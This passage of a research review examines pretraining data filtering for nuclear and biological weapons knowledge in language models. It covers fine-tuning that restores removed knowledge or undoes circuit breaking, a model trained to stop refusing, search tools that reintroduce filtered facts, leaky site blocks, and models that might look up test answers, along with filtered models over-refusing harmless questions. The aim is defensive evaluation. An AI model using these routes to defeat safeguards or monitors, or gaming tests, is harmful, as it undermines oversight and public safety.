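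OpenAI's more recent descriptions are vaguer. For GPT-5, OpenAI mentioned filtering data to "mitigate potential risks" and using classifiers for harmful or sensitive content, and gave sexual material involving minors as the example. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only one aim of filtering, to reduce personal information. OpenAI's longer summary for the EU describes the data as "filtered for quality and safety" but does not mention CBRN weapons. It also describes measures against content illegal under EU law, including keyword rules and classifiers, but a declassified report on a government website would not normally be illegal.

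Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) is similarly brief. Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The classification might include a CBRN filter like the one in Anthropic's experiment, or might only sort good writing from bad. Chen and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic uses their filter for the models it sells.

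A company that describes its filtering only briefly may still filter its data. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large developers have the resources for this work, but are so secretive that outsiders can't tell whether they do it. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

Some of the secrecy is easier to justify for nuclear text, because a list of removed documents could be as revealing as the Nth Country Experiment's withheld reading list. But a company could publish how many documents its nuclear filter removed, or how much worse the filtered model did on a private nuclear test, without identifying the documents.

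## What a model still knows after filtering

No developer appears to have published a score for what a model still knows about nuclear weapons after filtering, so the evidence has to come from related subjects. One group of researchers removed hazardous biology from the training text of fairly small models, and another removed general nuclear physics, mostly from the training text of smaller ones. Both groups used closed-book tests, in which a model has no search tool or documents and can draw only on its weights.

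### Closed-book results in biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were an "annealing" phase, which used a larger share of specialised and instructional text.

The text was filtered in two stages. For the first stage, a language model went through thousands of papers on hazardous biology and extracted technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. Software then searched the whole corpus for those terms, and any document with at least two went to the second stage, a small classifier that judged what the document was about. The word search cleared more than 90% of the documents without the classifier. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

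The strong version of the filter deleted everything the word search caught, with no second stage. This came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase. In the annealing phase, the weak version kept caught documents that the classifier scored low enough, so it deleted only 4.96% there. The classifier was still strict, deleting anything that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

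Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, the usual test of hazardous knowledge, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One kept the multiple-choice format but dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other never showed the model the options side by side, and software checked which answer the model gave the highest probability.

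| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the software scored the answers separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Filtering removed roughly half of that advantage while barely reducing general knowledge.

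Of the two biology columns, the one with separately scored answers is probably closer to the truth, because a side experiment suggests that multiple choice overstates the filtered models' knowledge. The researchers trained some of these models on falsified biology papers, hoping to plant wrong answers, but the scores often went up. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. Still, a model needs some knowledge of the subject to rule out two implausible options.

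All of this concerns biology, and the unfiltered model was not very good at it either. The researchers stopped training once it had passed 50% on the original test. They expect filtering to remove precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Some nuclear weapons knowledge is precise and rarely published, such as a measurement in one old report, but much of the rest is ordinary physics that appears in any textbook.

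### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering protects an open-weight model only if the missing knowledge is hard to restore by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers about hazardous biology. With one exception, the filtered models resisted this tampering better than models with the other safeguards tested. The researchers estimate that filtering held up more than ten times as long as the best existing safeguards applied after training.

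The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which adjusts the finished model, rather than its training data, so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biology, but it soon undid circuit breaking, presumably because that knowledge was still in the weights.

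O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is very much. The run took about 17 hours on two chips, and somebody who can manage 100 steps can probably manage several thousand. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text. Theirs came from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. It is unclear whether getting good text would be harder or easier for nuclear weapons, because much of the open literature is already available in bulk, but the people best able to sort it aren't allowed to.

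In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on filtered text, with medicine standing in for dangerous knowledge, and also used the documents that the filter had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction, which made the model slightly worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. Their largest model then had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, were enough for it to do so.

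That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of what the model had trained on. The figure for filtering alone is more worrying, because it is thousands of times smaller than the amount that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The two experiments measured different things, which probably explains most of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on style and vocabulary that even a little fine-tuning can teach. Their unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so it may not have been hard to match at predicting journal articles. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that depend on particular facts. A claim that a filtered model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

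### Removing nuclear physics papers

The closest thing to an experiment on nuclear knowledge comes from the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture that included about 40 million tokens of nuclear physics papers, or 0.25% of the training text. The papers came from the US Department of Energy's public research repository and from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post their work.

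The method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), builds on the idea of confining dangerous knowledge to parameters that the developer can later delete. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds four small modules of neurons beside it, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised code.

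When the model trains on a nuclear paper, the main block and the nuclear module predict the text together. The nuclear module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiment the rest of the model learned from such papers only about half the time. Nuclear knowledge therefore tends to build up in the module, and deleting the module after training removes much of that knowledge. A developer could also leave the module on for some users and off for others.

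Letting the rest of the model learn from these papers at all is a compromise between removing the knowledge and keeping the model capable. In a smaller trial on children's stories, where each module held one topic, keeping the rest of the model from learning those topics removed them most completely but weakened the model overall. Letting it learn from everything improved the model, but far more of the topics remained after removal.

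Roland and colleagues measured what was left with a figure called the compute ratio. It compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model that trained on everything. Both models predict the same unseen text, and each gets a loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts. The compute ratio converts the losses into amounts of training:

compute ratio = S(model's loss) ÷ S(baseline's final loss)

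Here S(ℓ) is the number of training steps the baseline needed to bring its loss down to ℓ. To find it, the researchers recorded the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

The number of steps is s, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. Solving the equation for s gives S(ℓ) = (A ÷ ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and that a model without its nuclear module predicts nuclear papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000. Its compute ratio on nuclear physics is 0.6. This doesn't mean 60% of the nuclear knowledge survived, because much of what a model needs to predict a physics paper is English, mathematics and academic style, which it can learn elsewhere. In the trial on children's stories, models that had never trained on the removed topics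 still scored 0.78 on them. Even a perfect filter wouldn't bring the ratio to zero, so a filtered model should be compared with one that never trained on the removed text.

By that comparison, GRAM did well, scoring 0.77 on the removed story topics, almost the same as filtering. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on a small sample of the removed stories, the GRAM model rose to 0.86 and the filtered model to 0.87. A model treated with an unlearning method started at 0.84 and rose to 0.98, nearly a full recovery. In an 800-million-parameter model trained on the four specialist subjects, GRAM again roughly matched filtering.

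The main scores are averages across the removed subjects, so they don't show the result for nuclear physics alone. Two appendices cover it more directly. In one, the researchers tested the model on a single technical sentence about how atomic nuclei split. Without the nuclear module, the model became much worse at predicting specialist words such as "fission" and "scission", but hardly worse at predicting ordinary words. Switching the module back on reversed the change. The researchers picked the sentence to illustrate the effect, so it may be an unusually clear example. In the other appendix, they turned each module up gradually from off to fully on. The model got steadily better at predicting text on that module's subject, including nuclear physics, until it roughly matched the baseline, and its prediction of general text stayed the same.

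These results are about general nuclear physics, and nobody asked the models about weapons. A model that is bad at predicting fission papers would probably be bad at explaining a weapons report, but the experiment can't confirm that. The labels depended on a text's source rather than its content, so a web page explaining a chain reaction would have counted as general text, and the main part of the model would have learned from it as usual. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

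### Model size and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on everything else. GRAM followed the same pattern. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend for medicine.

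Roland and colleagues think this happens because a small model is still learning how language works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned this, so more of its improvement comes from specialist facts, and filtering removes the text it would learn them from. The trend is encouraging because commercial models are much larger than any in the study. But it is an average over nuclear physics, cybersecurity and a programming language, and the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

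They also found that fine-tuning restored less of the removed knowledge in larger models. This result is weaker than it looks because they used the same half a million tokens at every size, while the original training text grew about a hundredfold. The larger models therefore got much less fine-tuning relative to their original training.

The most relevant test for nuclear text may be one in which half of the training data had no labels. An ordinary filter can't remove a nuclear paper that nobody has labelled, so the model learns from it. In this test, filtering had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects and GRAM had 0.60. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

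The researchers suspect the cause is the same effect that lets Shilov and colleagues' method work even when some relevant documents aren't labelled, though they haven't confirmed this directly. Once training on labelled papers has specialised a module, most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled papers is also stored in that module.

This tolerance of missing labels could be useful for nuclear text. But the unlabelled half of the data was presumably much like the labelled half, whereas a real filter would tend to miss scans and translations. A module that specialised in clean English papers might not capture what the model learns from the documents the filter missed, and GRAM's advantage could shrink.

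### How a filtered model answers

A model that lacks the facts may still produce an answer. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common medical questions, the models used medical words but almost never correctly. One answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and others gave fluent but false answers. A filtered model might give similar errors to a student asking about arms control or to someone trying to build a weapon, though errors are less of a concern in the second case.

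The developer can train the model to refuse instead. Filtering could make this harder, because a model has to recognise a dangerous subject to decline it, but Rathi and Radford found that the effect depends on the type of filter. After the same refusal training, a model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as one trained on unfiltered data, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

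The researchers suspect that the first model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to make finer distinctions. In their tests, filtered models struggled to separate two branches of medicine, neurology and infectious disease. A nuclear filter might cause a similar problem. A model that knows little about anything nuclear may be unable to tell a question about reactor safety from one about weapons, and refuse both.

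### Working out the missing facts

A model may be able to reconstruct some of what a filter removed. If several surviving documents each mention part of a result, the model could put the parts together. It could also calculate the result from general physics.

Some evidence suggests that models learn more from small amounts of text than one might expect. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from occasional quotations in the English web pages it was trained on. They also note that a text can make a model better at a subject without containing any facts about it, so a classifier that looks for dangerous facts would miss such a text.

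The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment worked out a weapon design without the classified literature, though they had years and help from outside experts. Physics is probably easier to reconstruct than biology, because so much of it follows from general laws. It is hard to deduce how a virus behaved in a particular experiment without reading the results. But physics also depends on measured numbers, which reasoning alone won't supply. A filter is therefore likely to hide specific results better than principles.

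The best evidence against models inferring the facts that were filtered out is that filtered models fell further behind the baseline as model size increased. If larger models were inferring the missing facts, they should have caught up. However, these experiments measured how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Leading models now reason at length before they answer, and none of these studies tested whether a filtered model could derive a missing fact that way. The models were also far too small to be good at it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is much more capable, but its high biology scores don't show whether it inferred missing facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what its filters left in.

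A developer could make reconstruction harder by removing more of the related physics, but that would make the model less useful to everyone else. Anthropic calls this an open problem for both filtering and GRAM, since some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Nuclear weapons look like a fairly bad case because they share physics with reactors.

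### Anthropic's doubts about filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a 2026 post on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering is attractive because if a model contains little knowledge of a dangerous subject, nobody can extract that knowledge by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights.

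When Anthropic removed only text directly about these weapons, the model's abilities changed relatively little. Removing more gave mixed results. Wei thought further research could improve the results, but that this would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred to block dangerous questions and answers with classifiers, which are also easier to update.

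Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to settle the question. O'Brien wanted to know how far dangerous ability had fallen compared with harmless knowledge of related subjects. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or long practical tasks. Anthropic might have extrapolated from simpler experiments without running the full ones.

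O'Brien also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing deleted documents with general biology text prevented most of the damage to ordinary biological knowledge. If Anthropic left the gap unfilled or filled it with unrelated text, its results would make filtering look more damaging than it has to be.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Wei was asking whether filtering could make a leading model with access to tools safe enough to release. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether it could keep the filtered knowledge out of a much weaker model even when somebody tampers with it. Filtering could well achieve the second without achieving the first. The published part of Anthropic's work also fits Wei's description, since its 2025 filter removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But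 a company's brief summary of unpublished experiments is hard to evaluate, and a reviewer would ask the same questions O'Brien does.

Wei did not discuss nuclear weapons, where the trade-off might be different. Far fewer people need detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons than need biology, so a narrow filter would do less damage, though a broad one could be just as damaging as the broad biology filter Wei described.

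Someone in the same online discussion said that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN text from the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to this person, the aim was to keep the model below ASL-3, the level at which company policy requires stricter safeguards, but the model did not end up clearly below it. The system card supports the last part. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

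The card's description of the training data mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" but does not link them to weapons. Anthropic later used the same phrase for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how any filter affected the model's nuclear knowledge anyway, because Anthropic left nuclear testing of Opus 4 to the NNSA. The NNSA gives the company only high-level results, which the company doesn't publish.

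Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. According to the post, Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data" as well but had not gained enough assurance against misuse. The phrase could refer to training examples in which a model uses tools to research a subject, in which case Anthropic had only widened its training filter. It could also refer to the pages that tools retrieve while the model is answering, which would mean Anthropic had also tried to keep dangerous documents out of the model's context and found that insufficient too.

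## How a search tool puts the removed text back

Jerry Wei expects search tools to make filtering matter less. Whether he is right depends on how well a model can use a text about a subject it never learned in training. When the text is short and contains the answer, filtered models have used it almost as well as unfiltered ones, at least in biology. The results are less clear when a model has to find the right documents itself, or learn a whole subject from them.

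### One search, step by step

Suppose a developer has filtered every account of the Nth Country Experiment out of a model's training data, and a user asks how many physicists took part. The model can take the experiment's name from the question and search for something like "Nth Country Experiment participants". The search engine has already copied many web pages into an index.

Many search systems rank pages by meaning as well as by matching words. A program converts each page into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and converts the query into another. The system then scores every page:

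score of page j = q · uⱼ

Here q is the query's vector and uⱼ is the page's. The dot means that the system multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in uⱼ and adds up the results. Pages on the same subject as the query tend to score highly, and the system returns the highest-scoring pages first.

This ranking doesn't use the language model's weights, so filtering the model's training data doesn't change which pages a given query returns. *C²U in RAG* (2026), a paper on keeping chosen concepts out of search results, similarly notes that removing knowledge from a model's weights doesn't determine what an unchanged index will return.

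The model then reads the results and decides which pages to open. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of how models search, one tool returned up to ten results and another fetched the full text of any page the model picked. The model could take up to 250 steps on each question, so a poor first query did little harm.

One page might give the number of physicists as two and another as three. The model could compare the dates and work out that two physicists started the work and a third joined before one of them left. It could explain this in a sentence or two, even though it had learned nothing about the experiment in training.

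Some systems use a separate model to read the pages. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a paper on training small models to search, includes the instructions for one. The reading model must summarise the relevant information in one to three sentences, use only what is in the documents, and report when it finds nothing helpful. Filtering facts out of this model's training data would hardly matter, because its instructions already forbid it to rely on what it learned in training.

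### The argument in *UnUnlearning*

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, made the general argument that removing knowledge from a model can't stop the model from using it. "Ununlearning" is their word for putting knowledge back through the context after a developer has removed it or kept the model from learning it. They wrote the idea roughly like this:

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

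If a model lacks knowledge of a forbidden subject but has a suitable explanation in its prompt, it gives about the same answers to questions on that subject as a version of the model that has the knowledge.

The paper's example is a model whose information about tigers has been removed. The model can still use the words "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can tell it that a tiger is a big striped cat and then ask about tigers. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but the model needs that word to describe zebras. Similarly, it needs some of the physics behind nuclear weapons to explain reactors.

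The argument applies even to perfect unlearning, which would produce a model that behaved as if it had never seen the forbidden texts. Pretraining data filtering tries to achieve the same result directly. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. They expected this filtering to be imperfect too, partly because the same question can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

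*UnUnlearning* presents an argument without experiments, and it uses the easy example of a tiger, which can be defined in one sentence using ideas that almost any model has. Explaining a technical field may take hundreds of pages and depend on ideas that a filter has also removed, so a reader could accept the argument and still doubt that a model could learn nuclear engineering from a few search results.

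### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on the filtered models they had built for *Deep Ignorance*. They took 1,000 abstracts from a collection of papers on hazardous biology, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a four-choice question from each one.

Each question had to make sense without the paper and be answerable from the abstract. Without the abstract, an expert should still have known the answer, but a non-expert should have struggled. The researchers chose in advance which letter would be correct and asked Claude not to make the correct answer the longest, a flaw of the standard biology test.

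Each model took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract as well. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the closed-book test but much better on the open-book test, where they nearly matched the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it learned in training.

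The result changed when the researchers added circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of a chosen subject. They attached small trainable components to six of the model's layers and trained them to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text but turn it at right angles to its original direction on hazardous text. The original and new activity vectors would then score zero in the multiply-and-add calculation that search systems use. This change is supposed to destroy the information that the rest of the model needs to give an answer.

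Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the open-book test, even though the text they were given contained the answer. They also did badly with a second version of the method, which adds training against deliberate disturbances to the model's internal activity.

The combination has a weakness in open-weight models, because even harmless fine-tuning soon undoes circuit breaking. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood combined attacks.

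Circuit breaking is more promising for a hosted model, whose weights users normally can't alter, but it would also hinder legitimate readers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to read about a subject it never learned can be useful. A developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. Circuit breaking would largely prevent the model from using those papers.

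### Limits of the open-book test

The researchers compare their test to a search tool that always finds the right page, with "no noisy, misleading, or conflicting information". Their models never had to write a query or choose between sources. Each answer also came from a single abstract, which briefly states a paper's main findings. An old technical report, by contrast, may be hundreds of pages long, with garbled equations and blacked-out paragraphs, and the useful result may make sense only alongside two other reports.

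It also isn't clear how much understanding the questions required. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but they asked Claude for challenging questions that needed "solid background knowledge" even with the paper open. A model could often have answered trivial questions by matching words in the abstract to one of the four options. The filtered models' success is more worrying if the questions did need background knowledge.

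The test may also understate how much a search tool restores, because the models were small and had no training in following instructions. Leading models are far better at interpreting text, so a filtered model of their size might make much better use of a difficult document. The test is good evidence that filtering doesn't stop a model from finding an answer stated on a page, but weak evidence about research that draws on many pages.

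### Searching for unfamiliar facts

A model with a search tool often starts from what it already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* examined this with BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long browsing sessions. Without a search tool, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When models had a tool, more than half of their queries centered on information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a page they had retrieved.

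The researchers then deleted from the index every document that supported a correct answer. Six models averaged 6.2% accuracy with this index, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search. They had apparently been using search largely to confirm guesses, and they often abandoned a correct guess when they found no support for it. Even when the four models examined did find supporting evidence, it influenced their next few steps less than a third of the time.

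To see how models search when they have no good guess, the researchers commissioned 335 new questions. Each depended on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, such as a minor software flaw or a sports result. All 11 models scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it. Their scores with search were on average about 29 percentage points lower than their BrowseComp scores, which ranged from 51.4% to 77.3%.

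The new questions don't seem to have been harder in themselves, because human testers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Missing knowledge therefore probably makes a model worse at searching. But the models knew almost none of the answers beforehand and still did roughly as well as the human testers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

These models lacked only particular facts. Their training data didn't cover the new software flaw, but it did cover what software flaws are and where people report them. A model trained without any nuclear weapons literature might also lack the vocabulary to write a good query. If a user remembers only that some physicists once tried to design a bomb from library books, an unfiltered model can supply the name "Nth Country Experiment". A filtered model would have to search for the description and get the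 name from the results. That might take one extra search for a famous experiment, but it could take many more for an obscure report with an uninformative title.

Training can also make a model less dependent on its own knowledge. *AdaSearch* (2025) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained to search and one trained to answer from its weights. The version trained to search did so for every question, even when it didn't need to, and was more accurate overall. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that practised searching during pretraining so that it would look up what it didn't know. The benefits lasted through its later training. If developers adopt this approach widely, gaps in a model's knowledge may matter less.

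### Learning a subject from documents

After a model finds the documents, it still has to learn from them. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this learning separately by giving models all the text they needed. Experts wrote or collected 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product or the results of an experiment. They then set 1,899 tasks that depended on this material. One model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the material.

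When given the material, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worse as the texts got longer. They were also worse at working out a rule from data than at applying a rule stated in the text, which would matter to anyone trying to reconstruct a result from scattered measurements. Most failed answers ignored something relevant in the text, most misapplied something in it, and many did both.

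These scores understate how well the models read. Tasks had an average of 16.6 requirements, and an answer that missed one counted as a failure. A model that met each of 17 requirements 92% of the time, independently, would meet all of them about 24% of the time, so it could use most of a text correctly and still get a score like GPT-5.1's.

Better methods of handling the text have helped only a little. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods and found limited gains over putting the whole text in the context. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) reports 28.1%, again with GPT-5.1, as the best published result. But OpenAI has released much stronger models since then, and they may well do better without any special method.

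All the models in *CL-bench* could draw on broad general knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested models that were closer to complete ignorance of a field. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931, then tested whether the models could learn to program. They put a few Python programs in the context and gave each model 100 attempts at writing each new program.

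Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, a model turned a program for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models of the same design trained on the modern web, which contains a lot of code, did far better. The models trained on old text improved with size, but slowly.

The training text for talkie also ends before the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, so talkie is close to a model with the nuclear weapons literature filtered out. The match is imperfect because some later text got past the researchers' filter, and the model contains a little information about the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also tested programming, not physics, and a handful of programs is a poor substitute for a textbook. Still, the result suggests that a model with no background in a field may copy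 from the documents it is given without understanding them well enough to do much else.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss with a browser

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of a partly filtered model with web access. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous somebody could make gpt-oss-120b after downloading it. The researchers trained a private version to stop refusing dangerous requests and to use a web browser better on biology questions. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

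The private version improved substantially on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing, so it is hard to tell how much the browser contributed. The private version scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of the four main tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.

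OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers concluded the private version had not reached "High" capability in biology, OpenAI's label for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. One of the tests used procedures that biologists had written up from their own work and that were not online, so the model couldn't retrieve them with a browser. James Frank of Livermore had a similar doubt about stolen bomb blueprints.

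The browser was much less useful in cybersecurity. In 74% of its attempts at hacking challenges, the model didn't try to browse, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from problems like managing its time badly or giving up too early, which reading more pages wouldn't fix. A search tool therefore helps most when the model lacks written information. Nuclear weapon design involves plenty of such information, but also calculation and judgement.

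Wallace and colleagues also looked for an effect of the filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology training data had not been reduced in the same way. After similar training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. This suggests that halving several biology datasets made little difference, though it doesn't show what a thorough filter would have done. The researchers did not try training the model on the documents that the CBRN filter had removed, but they say somebody might gain more by doing so.

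### What filtering may still take away

A filtered model with a search tool can probably answer most questions that a single readable page answers. Filtering probably hurts it more on work that requires choosing among many documents. An unfiltered model might recognise that two reports describe the same programme under different names, or that a figure in one of them can't be right. A filtered model may have to accept both reports as written, and the public literature on nuclear weapons contains many errors and guesses.

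Filtering may also help developers monitor hosted models. An unfiltered model can answer from its weights, so the developer can check only the question, any reasoning and the answer. A model that lacks the facts has to search for them, so the developer can also check its queries and the pages it reads.

No public experiment appears to have tested any of this on nuclear text. In a fairly simple one, researchers could give the same search tool to two models that differ only in whether their training data included the open nuclear literature, then ask both harmless history questions, some answered by one page and others requiring several. GRAM's removable nuclear module is a convenient way to make such a pair, but the models Roland and colleagues trained are probably too small to search well.

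## Restricting what a model's search tool can fetch

When a hosted model has to look up nuclear facts, its developer can refuse a query, keep certain sites out of the results, check a page before the model reads it, pass on only part of the page, or record the searches for later review. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce these controls, because whoever runs the model chooses the search tool.

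OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published some details of search controls, but mostly for biology, cybersecurity, privacy or cost. None appears to have described one made for nuclear documents. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues criticise research agents in general for lacking protections suited to each stage of their work.

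### Refusing a query

The developer can run a classifier on each query and refuse to send the concerning ones to the search engine. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that could do this for biology. A fast classifier picks out text about biology, and a slower reasoning model then sorts it into categories ranging from general explanation to weapons work. The system covers the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

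OpenAI tuned the fast classifier to catch at least 95% of biology text. In testing it caught 96.0%, with a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it flagged was not biology. Those errors lead only to an extra check. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples in a deliberately difficult set, with a precision of 64.7%. About a third of what it flagged was therefore safe, and in those cases a user could lose a legitimate answer.

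A query is usually too short to reveal much. A student and a would-be weapon designer could both search for "Nth Country Experiment participants", and any sensitive detail would be on the page rather than in the query. Sometimes there is no query, because Claude can open any address that the user supplies, as well as addresses from earlier results, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*.

OpenAI uses a similar two-step monitor for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI says the monitor covers biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity. The first step would presumably treat a question about nuclear weapons as off-topic and let it through, though the model might still refuse to answer, and OpenAI may have nuclear controls it hasn't described.

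### Blocking sites

OpenAI also stops ChatGPT agent from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities, but doesn't name the sites. Google's *URL context*, the documentation for a tool that lets Gemini models read web pages, describes a content moderation check on every address. If an address fails, the tool returns the status "unsafe" instead of the page. Google doesn't define its safety standards there or make clear whether the check covers the page's text or only its address. A government archive or university library would probably pass either company's check.

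Blocking by address works badly for documents that people have copied. After Los Alamos withdrew its technical reports, outsiders put many of them back online, and a block on the laboratory's site would miss those copies. The developer would have to find every copy and keep looking for new ones. The search tool may also hold a copy. Google's tool checks an internal cache before the live web, so it could perhaps return a document that the publisher has deleted.

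Address blocks can also remove too much. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains how companies that build products on Claude can list the sites it may or may not reach. An entry for the search tool can cover part of a site, but the fetch tool compares only the domain, which identifies the whole site. An entry for a single folder or report therefore never matches anything, and a company that wanted to keep the fetch tool away from one report would have to block the entire site. The Federation of American Scientists reposted the Los Alamos reports, and blocking its site would also block its policy writing.

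A block may sometimes fail even for sites on the list. In the forum post *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer using OpenAI's search tool reported that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is one person's experience, and the fault may be easy to fix.

A list of permitted sites is much more reliable, because the tool can't fetch a new copy posted on any other site. It would suit a homework assistant that needs only a few encyclopedias and textbooks, but a general research assistant would lose most of its usefulness.

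These lists also protect only against a product's users, because the company that builds the product decides what goes on them. The company can connect the model to its own search software, and the model's developer then can't control what that software fetches and can check only the text that comes back.

### Site blocks that serve other purposes

Developers sometimes block sites for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes blocking sites that contain test answers, so that a model can't get a high score by looking them up. In a hacking exercise, for example, the model is supposed to break into a system to find a secret string of text, but it might find the string in a published solution.

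OpenAI did not consider these address blocks sufficient. A model could come across a partial solution without looking for one, so OpenAI was also building classifiers to measure how much browsing affected the scores, and writing new tests that it would never publish. Address blocks are unlikely to work better for nuclear documents, because most developers don't know which documents matter, whereas the people who write a test know exactly what its answers look like.

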